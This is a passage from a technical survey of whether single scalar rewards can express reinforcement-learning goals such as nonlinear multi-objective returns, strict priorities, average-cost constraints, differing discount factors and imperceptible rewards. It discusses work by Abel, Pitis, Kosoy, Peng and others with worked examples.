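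Subramani and colleagues find that ESR with any number of rewards can express exactly the same goals as a function that gives each trajectory a number. A nonlinear function of one reward's return can also express all of these goals. The proof chooses the reward so that no two trajectories have the same return, then uses a function that maps each return to the right score. A similar trick, packing several signals into one number, failed for AIXI because AIXI averages the codes. It works here because the function decodes each return before any averaging. They acknowledge that this requires telling arbitrarily close numbers apart, which no real computer can do. A running tally is the practical way to get the same result.

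SER can express more. Subramani and colleagues give the example of wanting a certain trajectory to occur with a probability of at least 0.5, with no preference for higher probabilities. A function of trajectories has to score the desired trajectory above the others, which makes a probability of 0.9 better than 0.5. SER can express the goal with a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold. But a designer may need a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state to express everything that SER can in principle. An environment with ten states and four actions would then need 400 rewards.

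Regularised reinforcement learning adds a term to the goal that depends on the policy's action probabilities in each state. This term is often their entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. If an agent chooses between two levers that give the same reward, an entropy bonus makes choosing each with equal probability the only optimal policy. Calculating the bonus requires the action probabilities, so unlike an ordinary reward, it can't be calculated from a record of what the agent observed and did.

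The comparison covers only stationary policies. Subramani and colleagues point out that their negative results also hold when policies can use the history, since stationary policies are still among those to rank. But some of their positive results fail, and SER and ESR can then each express goals that the other cannot. Suppose one agent tosses a coin to choose a lever and pulls it twice, while another tosses a coin to decide which lever to pull first and then pulls the other. Both have expected totals of (1, 1), so SER must rank them equally. ESR can rank them differently, because the smaller of the two totals is always 0 for the first agent and always 1 for the second.

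The next table shows whether a single reward can express each kind of goal, first when the reward must be Markov in the original states and then when it may depend on the history.

| Goal | Markov reward | Reward based on history |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of expected returns | Yes | Yes |
| Nonlinear function of each outcome's totals (ESR) | Generally no | Yes |
| Risk-averse function of each outcome's return | Generally no | Yes |
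| Nonlinear function of expected returns (SER) | No | Generally no |
| Reaching a set probability, with no credit for more | No | No |
| Keeping a way back, in one known environment | Yes | Yes |
| Keeping a way back, in every environment | No | No |

According to Subramani and colleagues, if only finitely many trajectories are possible, every ranking of gambles that a function of trajectories cannot express must violate continuity or independence. They wonder whether going beyond such functions would gain much. The lever game violates independence. Levers A and B each score 0 alone, so they are equally good. Under independence, mixing A with B should then be no better than mixing B with itself, but the mixture of A and B scores one half.

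This is the first real disagreement between the two sides. A defender of the scalar view can call the preference for the toss a mistake, or can redescribe the outcomes so that a kidney given after a fair toss differs from a kidney given by decree. Redescribing the outcomes keeps the axiom, but it again means rewarding the agent for obeying a coin, and the designer has to know beforehand which coin is fair. Calling the preference a mistake is hard to accept in the hospital case, because the staff seem to be reasoning well. For most engineering goals, though, it is hard to find anyone who wants the chance itself rather than the long-run totals that come with it.

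### Strict priority

Someone who puts safety strictly first will not trade any amount of it for speed. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no real-valued function on pairs of real numbers (x, y) preserves this kind of order, in which x comes first and y only breaks ties. For each x, the pair (x, 1) ranks above (x, 0), so the function would have to give it a higher value, and some fraction would lie between the two values. The gaps for different values of x cannot overlap, so each would contain a different fraction. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so no such function exists.

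Debreu's result depends on having a continuum of values. The earlier code 1000x + y ranks pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999 correctly, and fails only when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a shortcut gains the delivery robot 1 point for speed but injures a pedestrian with probability e. If an injury costs K points, the shortcut is worth

1 − eK

on average, and the robot rejects it only if K is greater than 1/e. A risk of one in a thousand requires a penalty above 1,000, and a risk of one in a billion requires a penalty above a billion. No finite penalty is large enough for every environment.

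For any fixed problem with finitely many states and actions, one penalty is enough to make the best policy under a single reward the one that strict priority would pick. Such a problem has finitely many policies that don't randomise. Let δ be the smallest nonzero difference in expected safety between any two of them, and D the largest difference in expected speed. The designer then needs to count a unit of safety as more than D/δ units of speed. The single reward still won't rank all the policies correctly, because policies that randomise can differ in safety by arbitrarily small amounts. To find δ, the designer would also have to know the environment's probabilities.

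Alexander (2020), in *The Archimedean trap*, argues from such cases that ordinary reinforcement learning probably won't produce artificial general intelligence. The real numbers have the Archimedean property, which means that any positive amount, repeated often enough, exceeds any other amount, but some scales may lack it. For example, there could be an endless series of medical errors, each significantly worse than the one before, but all significantly better than killing the patient. If "significantly" always corresponds to at least some fixed gap in reward, the penalties for the errors must eventually exceed any finite penalty for a death. Alexander's less disputable example comes from mathematics, where logicians measure the strength of theories on a scale that lacks the Archimedean property.

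Alexander considers the objection that a very large number is as good as infinity and answers it with an example of two buttons. A red button always gives a reward of 1. A blue button gives an infinite reward on its 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th and every later press whose number is a power of two, and nothing otherwise. If the infinite reward is replaced with a million, then after 1,048,576 presses of the blue button, the agent must press it another 1,048,576 times to get the next million, so the red button gives more reward. The designer could double the blue button's reward each time, but Alexander replies that this amounts to writing the correct actions into the reward, which is possible only because the example is so simple.

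That reply is too strong for an agent with a limited lifetime. If the agent can make at most m presses, the red button can bring at most m in total, so a blue prize of m + 1 is always worth more. To set this number, the designer needs to know only how long the agent will run and what the red button pays, not when the blue prizes come. Alexander's argument is stronger if the lifetime has no limit, or if outcomes are random and the designer does not know how small the probabilities can be.

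It is also unclear whether people often want strict priority. Surgeons replace hips to relieve pain, although every operation carries some risk of death. A delivery robot that put pedestrians' safety strictly first would never leave the depot if each trip carried any risk. Strict priority is also awkward for an agent that learns its estimates from experience, since two noisy estimates of safety are almost never equal, so speed would almost never affect the choice. Many owners who say that safety comes first would probably be satisfied with a limit on risk.

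A vector reward has an advantage when one goal must take strict priority over another, because an agent can compare the entries in order and needs no exchange rate. Alexander would instead draw rewards from a number system that contains infinite values. An amount of safety paired with an amount of speed already behaves like one such number if any difference in safety outweighs every difference in speed. The pair can be called one reward or two, but it is not a real number, which the standard algorithms expect.

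### Limits on average cost

Suppose the delivery robot's owner wants shifts to be as short as possible but allows an average of one broken parcel per shift. If the robot can use only the hurried policy, the careful policy or a mixture of the two, its best choice is the morning coin toss, which averages 50 minutes and one breakage. No penalty per broken parcel makes the coin toss score higher than every other choice. At any penalty other than 10 minutes, one of the two policies scores higher on its own. At exactly 10 minutes, all mixtures score the same, including those that exceed the breakage limit.

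*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes the same difficulty in an agent that monitors two regions. The agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible in a neutral zone between them. From the zone it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to the zone. The best result is a third of the time in each place, which the agent achieves by always choosing evenly between its two actions. But if it receives a reward of 1 for time in the zone and λ₁ and λ₂ for time in the regions, it either keeps leaving the regions as soon as it can or stays in one forever. When both weights equal 1, every policy is optimal.

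Their solution is to let the weights change and to show them to the agent as part of its state. Write rᵢ for the reward for visiting region i and cᵢ for the required average. The agent's single reward at each step is

r₀ + λ₁(r₁ − c₁) + λ₂(r₂ − c₂)

where r₀ is the reward for being in the neutral zone. During training, the agent learns what to do for many fixed settings of the weights, which mathematicians call Lagrange multipliers. Once it is running, a separate rule updates each weight, in the simplest case after every step:

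new λᵢ = λᵢ − η(rᵢ − cᵢ), or 0 if this is negative

where η is a small positive number. A region that the agent neglects becomes more valuable until the agent goes there. The agent never settles on the best policy. It keeps switching between policies that would each break the requirements if it followed them forever.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run averages nevertheless meet the requirements with probability one and that the main objective falls short of the best possible value by at most a fixed multiple of η. They assume that some policy exceeds every requirement, that the rewards are bounded, and that the averages the agent measures between updates are unbiased. In a simulation with four regions and required shares of 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, all 100 runs met the requirements.

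They describe the weights as a form of memory, because each one records how far the agent has fallen behind. A little algebra shows how close this is to a telescoping reward. Write d for rᵢ − cᵢ. As long as the weight does not hit zero, squaring the update rule and rearranging gives

λᵢd = (old λᵢ² − new λᵢ²)/(2η) + ηd²/2

When we sum this over many steps, the squares cancel except for the first and last. Apart from the final term, which is small when η is small, the agent is penalized by the square of its accumulated shortfall. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) builds such a reward directly. (A CMDP is a Markov decision process with constraints.) The state includes a running record of the constraint, and each step's reward includes the change in a penalty on that record. The penalty is a Huber function, which is quadratic near zero and linear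 farther out, so the reward stays bounded.

If the limit applies to long-run averages, an agent with one reward and a tally can come very close to the goal by alternating, as it does with the levers. But when the limit is on what the owner should expect from a single shift, no later shift can offset the result, so the robot needs the coin to choose at random.

Other methods replace the limit on the average with a limit on every run. The 2026 paper attributes one such approach to Sootla and colleagues, in which the reward becomes minus infinity as soon as the agent has used up its allowance. The delivery robot would then have to be careful every day and would take 60 minutes instead of an average of 50. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) presents a more flexible method, which adds the cost so far to the state and subtracts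 from the reward when the agent violates the constraint. The method covers limits on the average cost, on the probability of a high cost and on the average of the worst cases, and it did better than leading alternatives on several benchmarks. An owner may have wanted to limit the worst cases in the first place, in which case the stricter goal is an improvement.

In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (2021), Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues consider a wider class of goals, including constraints, imitation of an expert and exploration for its own sake. In each, the agent must minimise a convex function of its occupancy. They show that a fixed reward cannot express such goals in general, and they recast the problem as a game between two players. One player sets a reward, the other finds a policy that maximises it, and the first changes the reward in response. In the lever game, the first player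 would raise the reward for whichever lever the agent had pulled less often. Each policy might pull only one lever, but their average would approach the even toss. An agent that acts only once could pick one of these policies at random.

The learner in this game receives one number per step, as does the agent with changing weights, so an algorithm designed for a single reward can do most of the learning in both cases. With a tally or weights in the state, one fixed formula produces every reward, and when the goal concerns long-run averages, the total of those rewards nearly matches it. In the game, the reward itself changes, and no single reward in the sequence expresses the goal, so maximising any one of them forever would not achieve it. The goal is instead expressed by the rule that changes the reward, which requires a separate record of each thing the designer cares about.

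## Goals that need memory or run on different clocks

The telescoping reward can express any expected scalarised return, but only because the agent's state includes a running tally. Defenders of a single reward usually let the state include as much history as the goal requires. Many of the negative results assume a fixed definition of the state, under which a single reward can fail even on simple goals.

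A Markov reward can fail to express a goal that depends on history, because one state can stand for many histories. Suppose an agent has only one state and chooses between two actions ten times, without discounting. It can produce 1,024 different sequences of actions. A reward that depends on the history can give each sequence a different total, because the reward at the last step can depend on all ten actions. A Markov reward here consists of two numbers, one for each action, so the total depends only on how often the agent chose each action. The 1,024 sequences therefore share at most 11 totals, and the reward cannot express a preference about the order of the actions.

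### Three kinds of task

In their 2021 work on Markov reward, Abel and colleagues ask which tasks a designer can express when someone has already settled the environment and its states. They consider deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in a given state, and three ways of stating a task:

- A set of acceptable policies. In the looser version, they only have to beat every other policy. In the stricter version, they must also tie for the highest return.
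- An ordering of policies. The designer might call some policies great, some good and some unacceptable, and leave the rest unranked.
- An ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. An example is to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, to reach a halfway point in under twenty.

For each kind, they prove that some tasks have no Markov reward. Their main counterexample is the one that Miura borrowed, in which the agent should choose different actions in two states. It is easiest to check with trajectories. The agent passes through the first state and then the second, and chooses action 1 or action 2 in each. Let a₁ and a₂ be the rewards for the two actions in the first state, and b₁ and b₂ the rewards in the second, after any discounting. The good trajectories earn

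a₁ + b₂ and a₂ + b₁

and the bad ones earn

a₁ + b₁ and a₂ + b₂

The rewards of the two good trajectories and those of the two bad ones both add up to a₁ + a₂ + b₁ + b₂, so the good trajectories cannot both earn more than the bad ones. Letting the designer choose the discount factor doesn't help, but recording the first action in the second state does.

A more natural example is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Suppose the agent may start in any cell, and that always moving up and always moving left are both optimal. Then up and left are both optimal in every cell, so a policy that zigzags between them is also optimal. To keep to one direction, the agent only has to remember its last move.

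Some failures are harmless. If two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, no reward can separate them, but few designers would want to. Other failures disappear under the looser version of the task. Suppose the only unacceptable policy in the two-state example is the one that chooses action 2 both times. Any reward that makes the other three policies tie for best makes this one tie as well. But if action 1 always earns 1 and action 2 earns 0, all three acceptable policies earn more than the unacceptable one.

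Abel and colleagues acknowledge that these failures come from requiring the reward to be Markov. They keep the requirement partly because it is standard and partly because the number of histories grows so quickly with length that an agent may be unable to learn a reward defined on them. They also ask whether the designer would have to change the states to match such a reward.

### Finding a reward or showing that there is none

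Abel and colleagues provide an algorithm for each kind of task that finds a suitable Markov reward if one exists and otherwise reports that there is none. For a set of acceptable policies, it works as follows:

1. Calculate each acceptable policy's occupancy.
2. List the neighbours of the set, which are the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state, and calculate their occupancies too.
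3. Treat the rewards as unknowns. Once the occupancies are known, the requirement that one policy beat another by at least ε is a linear inequality.
4. Use linear programming, a standard method for solving such systems, to look for rewards that satisfy every inequality with ε above zero.

Checking the neighbours is enough because an agent can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever lowering its return. Suppose every unacceptable neighbour is worse than every acceptable policy. A path of these changes that starts at an acceptable policy then never leaves the acceptable set, so the optimal policy it reaches is acceptable. A path that starts at an unacceptable policy must enter the set through an unacceptable neighbour, so the starting policy is no better than that neighbour and is therefore worse than every acceptable policy. With 20 states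 and three actions, there are about 3.5 billion deterministic policies, but each has only 40 neighbours.

The running time is polynomial, so it grows manageably with the size of the problem, but only if the rewards can take any value. For orderings of policies, Abel and colleagues prove that the problem becomes NP-hard when every reward must be 0 or 1, which means no known algorithm solves all cases quickly. Miura gives no algorithm for checking his corresponding conditions for several rewards. The designer also has to know the environment's transition probabilities.

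To see how often a suitable reward exists, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states, three actions and two acceptable policies. They tested 200 sets for each setting and varied six features, including the number of states and the discount factor. They plot the results without listing percentages, but the share of sets that a reward could express was below 100% in nearly every setting. It fell as the sets grew larger and especially as the acceptable policies became less alike. The failures therefore also occur outside contrived examples. But designers don't choose acceptable policies at random, so the share is weak evidence of how often rewards fail to express practical goals.

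They also tested one of the algorithm's rewards in the small grid with a goal and a fire, where the acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the fire. An agent trained with this reward quickly learned one of those policies, while an agent trained with the usual +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire learned slightly different behaviour.

### Two discount factors

Memory can be necessary even when each objective has an ordinary Markov reward of its own. Suppose an agent serves an impatient user, whose discount factor is 0.5, and a patient one, whose discount factor is 0.9. At each step it can produce either 2 units for the impatient user or 1 unit for the patient user. The designer wants to maximise the sum of the two users' discounted returns. Seen from the start, the choices are worth:

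| Step | 2 units for the impatient user | 1 unit for the patient user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.729 |

The best plan is to serve the impatient user twice and the patient user from then on, for a total of 2 + 1 + 8.1 = 11.1. Always serving the patient user is worth 10, and always serving the impatient one is worth 4.

No stationary Markov reward makes switching users at step 2 better than every other plan. The agent has only one state, so the reward is one number for serving the impatient user and another for serving the patient one. If one number is higher, the agent should always serve that user. If they are equal, every plan ties. This holds for any discount factor.

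Keeping the two rewards separate does not solve the problem either. Suppose an agent estimates each user's future return with that user's own discount factor and adds the estimates whenever it chooses an action. Both actions lead to the same state, so the estimated return from then on is the same. Only the immediate rewards differ, and 2 is more than 1, so the agent always serves the impatient user and ends up with the plan worth 4.

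Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, illustrates the same trap with procrastination. Each day the agent can play, which gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, or work, which gives 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Playing once and then working forever is worth 3.2, slightly more than working from the start, which is worth 3. So the agent plays today and plans to work tomorrow. The next day it faces the same choice and plays again, so it never works, and its total from the start is 1.

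### The impossibility theorem

Pitis proves that no way of combining the objectives can avoid this conflict while meeting four conditions:

- Rationality: each objective's preferences, and the combined preferences, satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.
- Dynamic consistency: the agent's preferences today about what to do tomorrow are the same as the preferences it will have tomorrow.
- Pareto indifference: if every objective is indifferent between two options, so is the combination.
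- Two technical conditions: the method must work for any set of individual preferences, including ones with different discount factors, and every objective must be able to influence the result.

The preferences concern what happens from a given state onward, regardless of how the agent got there. The theorem also assumes at least three policies, none of them a mixture of the other two.

The core of the proof is short. By Harsanyi's theorem, rationality and Pareto indifference make the combined value a weighted sum of the individual values, with fixed weights w₁ and w₂. Dynamic consistency means that each value is a reward now plus a discount factor times the value of what follows. Take two futures that begin with the same action, and let D₁ and D₂ be the differences in their value to each objective one step later. The immediate rewards cancel, so the difference in combined value now is

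w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂

The combined preferences have a discount factor γ of their own, so the same difference must also equal

γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂)

If the two futures have equal value under the second objective, D₂ is zero and γ must equal γ₁. If they have equal value under the first objective instead, γ must equal γ₂. A single γ can meet both requirements only if the two objectives have the same discount factor.

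Pitis escapes the contradiction by letting the weights depend on the history. At each step, he multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's own discount factor. To turn this into a single reward with discount factor γ, he adds one number yᵢ to the state for each objective. It starts at 1, and every step multiplies it by γᵢ/γ. The reward is then

w₁y₁r₁ + w₂y₂r₂

For the two users, suppose both weights are 1 and γ is 0.9. The patient user's factor stays at 1, while the impatient user's falls from 1 to about 0.56 and then 0.31. Serving the impatient user earns 2, 1.11 and 0.62 at steps 0, 1 and 2, while serving the patient user always earns 1. The agent switches to the patient user at step 2, and its discounted total is 11.1, which is the correct value.

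Pitis infers from the theorem that a scalarised approach is generally insufficient for combined preferences. This is true only if the reward has to be Markov in the original states, since his own solution is a single reward that is Markov once the state includes the extra factors. These factors add only one number per objective to the state, whereas storing the last H steps would make the number of states grow exponentially with H. When the discount factors are constant, as here, the yᵢ depend only on how many steps have passed, so adding a clock to the state is enough.

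The theorem does not specify γ. Pitis suggests several options, including the highest individual discount factor, and says that the choice is normative. The choice affects only comparisons between situations that follow different histories, because for plans that start from the same point, the γ in the reward's discounting cancels the γ in the extra factors.

A more serious difficulty is that the preferences at the first step now determine the agent's behavior forever. The impatient user gets 4 units and then nothing, although at any later step she would value 2 more units as highly as she did at the start. This seems unfair if the objectives belong to people, and more so if the agent will serve people who weren't there at the start. Pitis therefore proposes "historical discounting", which gradually reduces the influence of past preferences. At each step, the new factor is η times the old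 rule's result plus (1 − η) times the objective's current weight.

He tests this on the procrastinating agent, whose tastes now change over the first ten steps until it values only occasional play. With η = 1, it plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.2 by its original preferences. With η = 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every tenth step, which is worth 3.105. With η = 0, it plays for the first five steps and the value drops to 2.635. Moderate historical discounting therefore loses little value by the original preferences and lets later preferences influence what the agent does, although the agent is no longer perfectly consistent over time.

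### The size of the enlarged state

A clock adds little to the state, but a running tally can greatly increase the number of states. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, work out how much computation tracking such a tally requires when the goal is a nonlinear expected scalarised return.

They use the example of a taxi that serves two neighbourhoods, A and B, to illustrate the need for a tally. The taxi starts in A with three steps left. Giving a ride within a neighbourhood takes one step, and so does moving to the other neighbourhood. The taxi can give three rides in A, two in B or one in each, for totals of (3, 0), (0, 2) or (1, 1). If the goal is to maximise the product of the totals, one ride in each is best. The taxi must then give one ride in A before leaving for B, so it cannot decide whether to stay or leave from its location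 alone.

Standard algorithms find the best policy with a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it. Peng and colleagues make this value depend on the state s, the tally g and the number of remaining steps t. When no steps remain, the value is the scalarisation function applied to the tally:

V(s, g, 0) = f(g)

Before that, without discounting, it is

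V(s, g, t) = max over a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′, g + r(s, a), t − 1)

where r(s, a) is the vector reward and Σ is the sum over possible next states s′. For the taxi in A with tally (1, 0) and two steps left, moving to B leads to a final value of 1, while giving another ride in A leads to 0. Working backward in this way yields the best action for every combination of location, tally and time.

Discounted rewards can produce an enormous number of different tallies, so Peng and colleagues round each component down to a multiple of a small number α. If a task lasts T steps, has d objectives and gives at most 1 unit of each per step, there are about (T/α)^d rounded tallies. They give the running time as proportional to

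|S|²|A|(T/α)^d

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. (Repeating the calculation for each number of remaining steps adds a further factor of at most T.) The time is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions but exponential in the number of objectives. A search through whole trajectories would be exponential in T instead.

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of objectives. Suppose a robot has 50 locations and two objectives, each with a whole-number total from 0 to 100. There are 101 × 101 = 10,201 possible pairs of totals, so the 50 states become 510,050. A third such objective raises the number to about 51.5 million, and five objectives raise it to more than 500 billion. Not all of these combinations can occur, but an algorithm that fills in a complete table needs an entry for each one.

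Peng and colleagues also prove that their algorithm comes within any chosen margin ε of the best policy if α is small enough. The proof requires f to be smooth, meaning that nearly equal tallies have nearly equal values, so it does not cover the delivery robot's sudden 100-minute penalty. However, the robot's tally of breakages is a whole number, so it needs no rounding.

They tested the algorithm on a 15-by-15 grid in which a taxi had 100 steps to serve two to five queues of passengers. They compared it with a weighted sum, two methods that devote a fixed period to each queue in turn, and a form of Q-learning that takes past rewards into account. The table gives average scores over ten runs for two measures of fairness: the geometric mean of the queues' totals and the smallest total.

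| Queues | Geometric mean: Peng and colleagues | Geometric mean: best alternative | Smallest total: Peng and colleagues | Smallest total: best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.56 | 6.41 | 3.00 | 4.07 |
| 3 | 5.00 | 3.46 | 2.00 | 2.03 |
| 4 | 2.19 | 1.60 | 1.70 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 1.18 | 1.70 | 0.00 |

The weighted sum scored 0 on both measures throughout. The new algorithm had the highest average in 19 of the 22 comparisons, which included a second task where the agent collected resources and avoided enemies. On the taxi task, its advantage was clearest with four or five queues, but it scored lower than simple turn-taking on the smallest total with two and three queues. Peng and colleagues set α to 1, which is much coarser than their proof requires, so the guarantee does not cover these runs. The algorithm ran about 560 times as fast on a graphics processor as on an ordinary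 processor, which makes larger problems feasible but does not remove the exponential growth.

The algorithm works directly with vector rewards, so a designer who objects to rerouting because it enlarges the state would face the same enlargement with several rewards.

A table may be unsuitable. Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026) point out in *AETDICE* that when rewards can take any value, the tally is generally continuous, so even an environment with a handful of states has infinitely many once the tally is included. They train on a fixed set of recorded experience and do not list the combinations. Their state consists of the original state, the tally and the time, and the agent receives a telescoping reward. Existing single-reward algorithms then need only minor changes to handle an expected scalarised return. This gives the scalar view practical support, because designers can reuse methods built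 for ordinary rewards.

The full tally is often unnecessary. Kim and colleagues note that it is redundant when the goal is linear. The delivery robot's goal is linear in minutes and nonlinear only in breakages, so its state just needs to record whether it has broken zero, one, or at least two parcels. This only triples the number of states.

Vamplew and Foale add that an agent can do without the tally if it is the same every time the agent reaches a given state, and they list fully deterministic environments as an example. The taxi shows that that example needs a qualification, because its environment is deterministic but it has to act differently at two moments in the same place, so its location alone is not enough. A clock would be enough, since an agent in a deterministic environment can follow a fixed plan.

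Some nonlinear goals do not depend on totals. Mertens and colleagues describe a third criterion besides ESR and SER, in which the designer applies the scalarisation function to the reward vector at every step and adds up the results. They recommend it when the combination of rewards at a single moment matters in itself, for example because some combinations are dangerous. In their example of employees who work with toxic substances, this criterion would suit a substance that is harmful only above a certain daily dose, and an ordinary Markov reward could express the goal. But if the substance builds up in the body, the planner would need to know each employee's accumulated dose.

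## Whether the agent learns from observations as it learns from reward

An agent may take millions of steps to find a good policy even if its reward expresses its goal and its state holds all the history it needs. Its learning algorithm determines whether it learns as much from a signal in its observations as from the same signal in its reward.

### Where each signal enters

An ideal Bayesian planner such as AIXI, the agent in the forum exchange about pain sensors, learns from observations and rewards in the same way, since its hypotheses predict both. Suppose the delivery robot is such a planner and starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that hurrying down the stairs breaks a parcel half the time or that it does so one time in ten. After one breakage, the first hypothesis has a probability of 5/6. This probability doesn't depend on whether the breakage was signalled by a reward or an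 observation, or on how many minutes the owner thinks a parcel is worth. The reward has a further role only when the planner compares its options.

Most practical algorithms have no such hypotheses. Q-learning has an estimate Q(o, a) of the return that will follow action a after observation o. After each step it changes one estimate:

Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α[r + γ max Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a)]

Here r is the reward, o′ is the next observation, the maximum is over the next actions a′, and the small number α sets the speed of learning. The algorithm uses o to select which estimate to change and o′ to select which estimates to consult. The reward is part of the error in the square brackets, so it helps determine whether the estimate goes up or down.

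Suppose the estimate for hurrying down the stairs is −10, the best estimate at the bottom is −8, α is 0.1 and there is no discounting. The robot hurries, spends one minute and breaks a parcel. If the reward counts a breakage as 15 minutes, r is −16, the error is −16 − 8 + 10 = −14, and the estimate falls to −11.4. If the reward is speed alone and the robot only observes the breakage, the error is −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, and the estimate for hurrying rises to −9.9 even though the robot broke a parcel.

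Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, also give observations and rewards different roles. The observation is an input to the policy, and the return determines how strongly the algorithm raises or lowers the probability of the action that the policy chose. The forum post *Reward is not the optimization target* draws the broader conclusion that reward in deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with large neural networks) shapes the computations inside an agent, and that the trained agent will not come to value the reward signal primarily for its own sake. That prediction about trained networks does not follow from the update rule, but the rule does show that a reward can change a policy that never receives it as an input.

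Observations can also train a network if the designer adds a task of predicting them. In *Future Prediction Can be a Strong Evidence of Good History Representation*, Kwon, Yang and colleagues (2024) separate this training completely from learning from reward. In one phase, a network learns to summarise the history well enough to predict future observations. In the other, they freeze that network and use rewards to train a policy that takes the summary as input. In some tests, they encode the rewards in the observations, which makes the prediction task easier.

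In a preliminary test, an agent had to find a target it could not see, using a noisy signal of whether its last move had brought it closer. The two-phase method reached about the same return as training the whole system on reward, which was slower when it started from scratch. Returns were higher when the predictions were more accurate, but Kwon and colleagues also found that the policy could still be hard to learn after the predictions had become accurate.

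### The hidden coin

Rerouting can also give a policy new information. Suppose a coin lies under a cup, with heads and tails equally likely, and an agent guesses ten times which side is up. The coin doesn't move between guesses. Each correct guess earns a reward of 1, and the agent observes nothing else.

If the policy does not take the reward as an input, each guess has an even chance of being right, so the agent averages 5 correct guesses out of 10. Remembering its own guesses does not help, and practice does not help either, because someone tosses the coin again before every game. If the designer copies the reward into the observations, the agent can repeat a guess that earned a reward and switch after one that did not. The first guess still has an even chance of being right, but the agent gets the other nine right, for an average of 9.5.

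In the second case, the reward trains the agent over many games to repeat successful guesses and switch after failures. Within a game, it is also evidence about the coin. A learner that keeps updating during a game can respond to its rewards without observing them, because a successful guess raises its estimate for that side. A policy that is fixed after training can respond to rewards only if it observes them.

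The gain of 4.5 correct guesses is no evidence that the signal works better in observations than in a reward vector, because a policy that received the same vector as an input would also average 9.5. A fair comparison has to give both policies the same inputs, or it will measure the value of the extra information.

After training, an agent still needs any signal it relies on in its observations, but it may no longer need one it learned from as reward. The agent that averages 9.5 needs to see the result of its first guess in every game, and without that display its average falls back to 5. Vamplew and Foale's warning about running tallies concerns this kind of dependence. By contrast, a robot that learned from a penalty for breakages can keep taking the stairs slowly after its owner removes the sensors that detected them, as long as the best way to take the stairs does not depend on what it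 has already broken. In such cases, the designer can keep the penalty in r′ and leave breakages out of the observations.

### Rewards that the agent cannot perceive

Some goals concern things the agent never sees. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to a malaria charity to save someone in Africa. She usually cannot see the result when it happens, and may never see it.

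Kosoy shows that an agent may be unable to learn anything when its reward depends on the hidden state of a partially observable environment. Her example has a starting state with reward 0.5, a good state with reward 1 and a bad state with reward 0. One of two actions always leads to the good state and the other to the bad one. The agent does not know which is which, and it cannot learn this from experience because every state produces the same observation.

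The designer could replace the hidden reward with its expected value, given what the agent has observed. This turns a goal the agent cannot perceive into an ordinary reward that it can calculate from its history. Every policy keeps the same expected total reward, so the same policies are best. In the example, if the two possibilities are equally likely, the substitute reward is always 0.5 and all policies tie, as they do in expectation under the hidden reward.

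However, the substitute changes how we measure learning. Kosoy uses Bayesian regret, the gap between the agent's expected total reward and that of a reference agent that knows the true environment from the start. With γ = 0.9, an agent that cannot learn has an expected discounted total of 5. Under the true reward, the reference agent gets 0.5 at first and 1 at every later step, for a total of 9.5, so the regret is 4.5. Under the substitute, the reference agent also gets 0.5 at every step, so the regret is zero even though the agent knows just as little about the environment. Kosoy adds that the substitute is a more complicated function than the original reward, which may make it much harder for a general-purpose algorithm to compute a good policy.

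She therefore restricts the hidden states to differences that could show up in the agent's observations. She also requires the reward to be a continuous function of these states, and the reward for a gamble between states to be the probability-weighted average of their rewards. She proves that for any such reward there is an experiment the agent can perform whose result, on average, equals the reward at the moment the experiment began. Performing the experiment may interfere with the agent's task. In one of her examples, an agent shapes scrap metal into paperclips inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to check its progress, but opening the shutter makes the machinery ruin the metal, so the agent has to keep it closed most of the time.

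Kosoy also proves an upper bound on regret for a simpler case in which the agent sees the state but does not know what the state is worth. For example, a robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight can tell the metals apart by sight but has to find out by experiment which is heavier. As γ approaches 1, the average regret per step shrinks at worst like the cube root of 1 − γ, apart from a logarithmic factor, while the corresponding term for visible rewards shrinks like the square root. If 1 − γ is one in a million, these roots are 0.01 and 0.001. This difference is what we would expect if the agent has to spend time on experiments, but both results are upper bounds, so they do not prove that learning must be slower when rewards are hidden.

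More reward signals would not help an agent that has to learn from its own inputs, because it could not perceive the additional ones either. If someone else trains the agent, the training algorithm can respond to a signal that the policy never observes. In Kosoy's first example, if a trainer can see the hidden state and supply the reward to Q-learning's update, the estimates will soon favour the right action, even though the policy's input never changes.

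### A value function for each component

Separate components can also change how well an agent learns to maximise their sum. The main experiments on this date from 2017 to 2022 and used games and simulated robots. van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, split a reward R into components R₁ to Rₙ. Their method, HRA, gives each component k a value function Qₖ and trains it toward its own target:

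Rₖ + γ max Qₖ(o′, a′)

The agent adds the value functions and takes the action with the highest sum.

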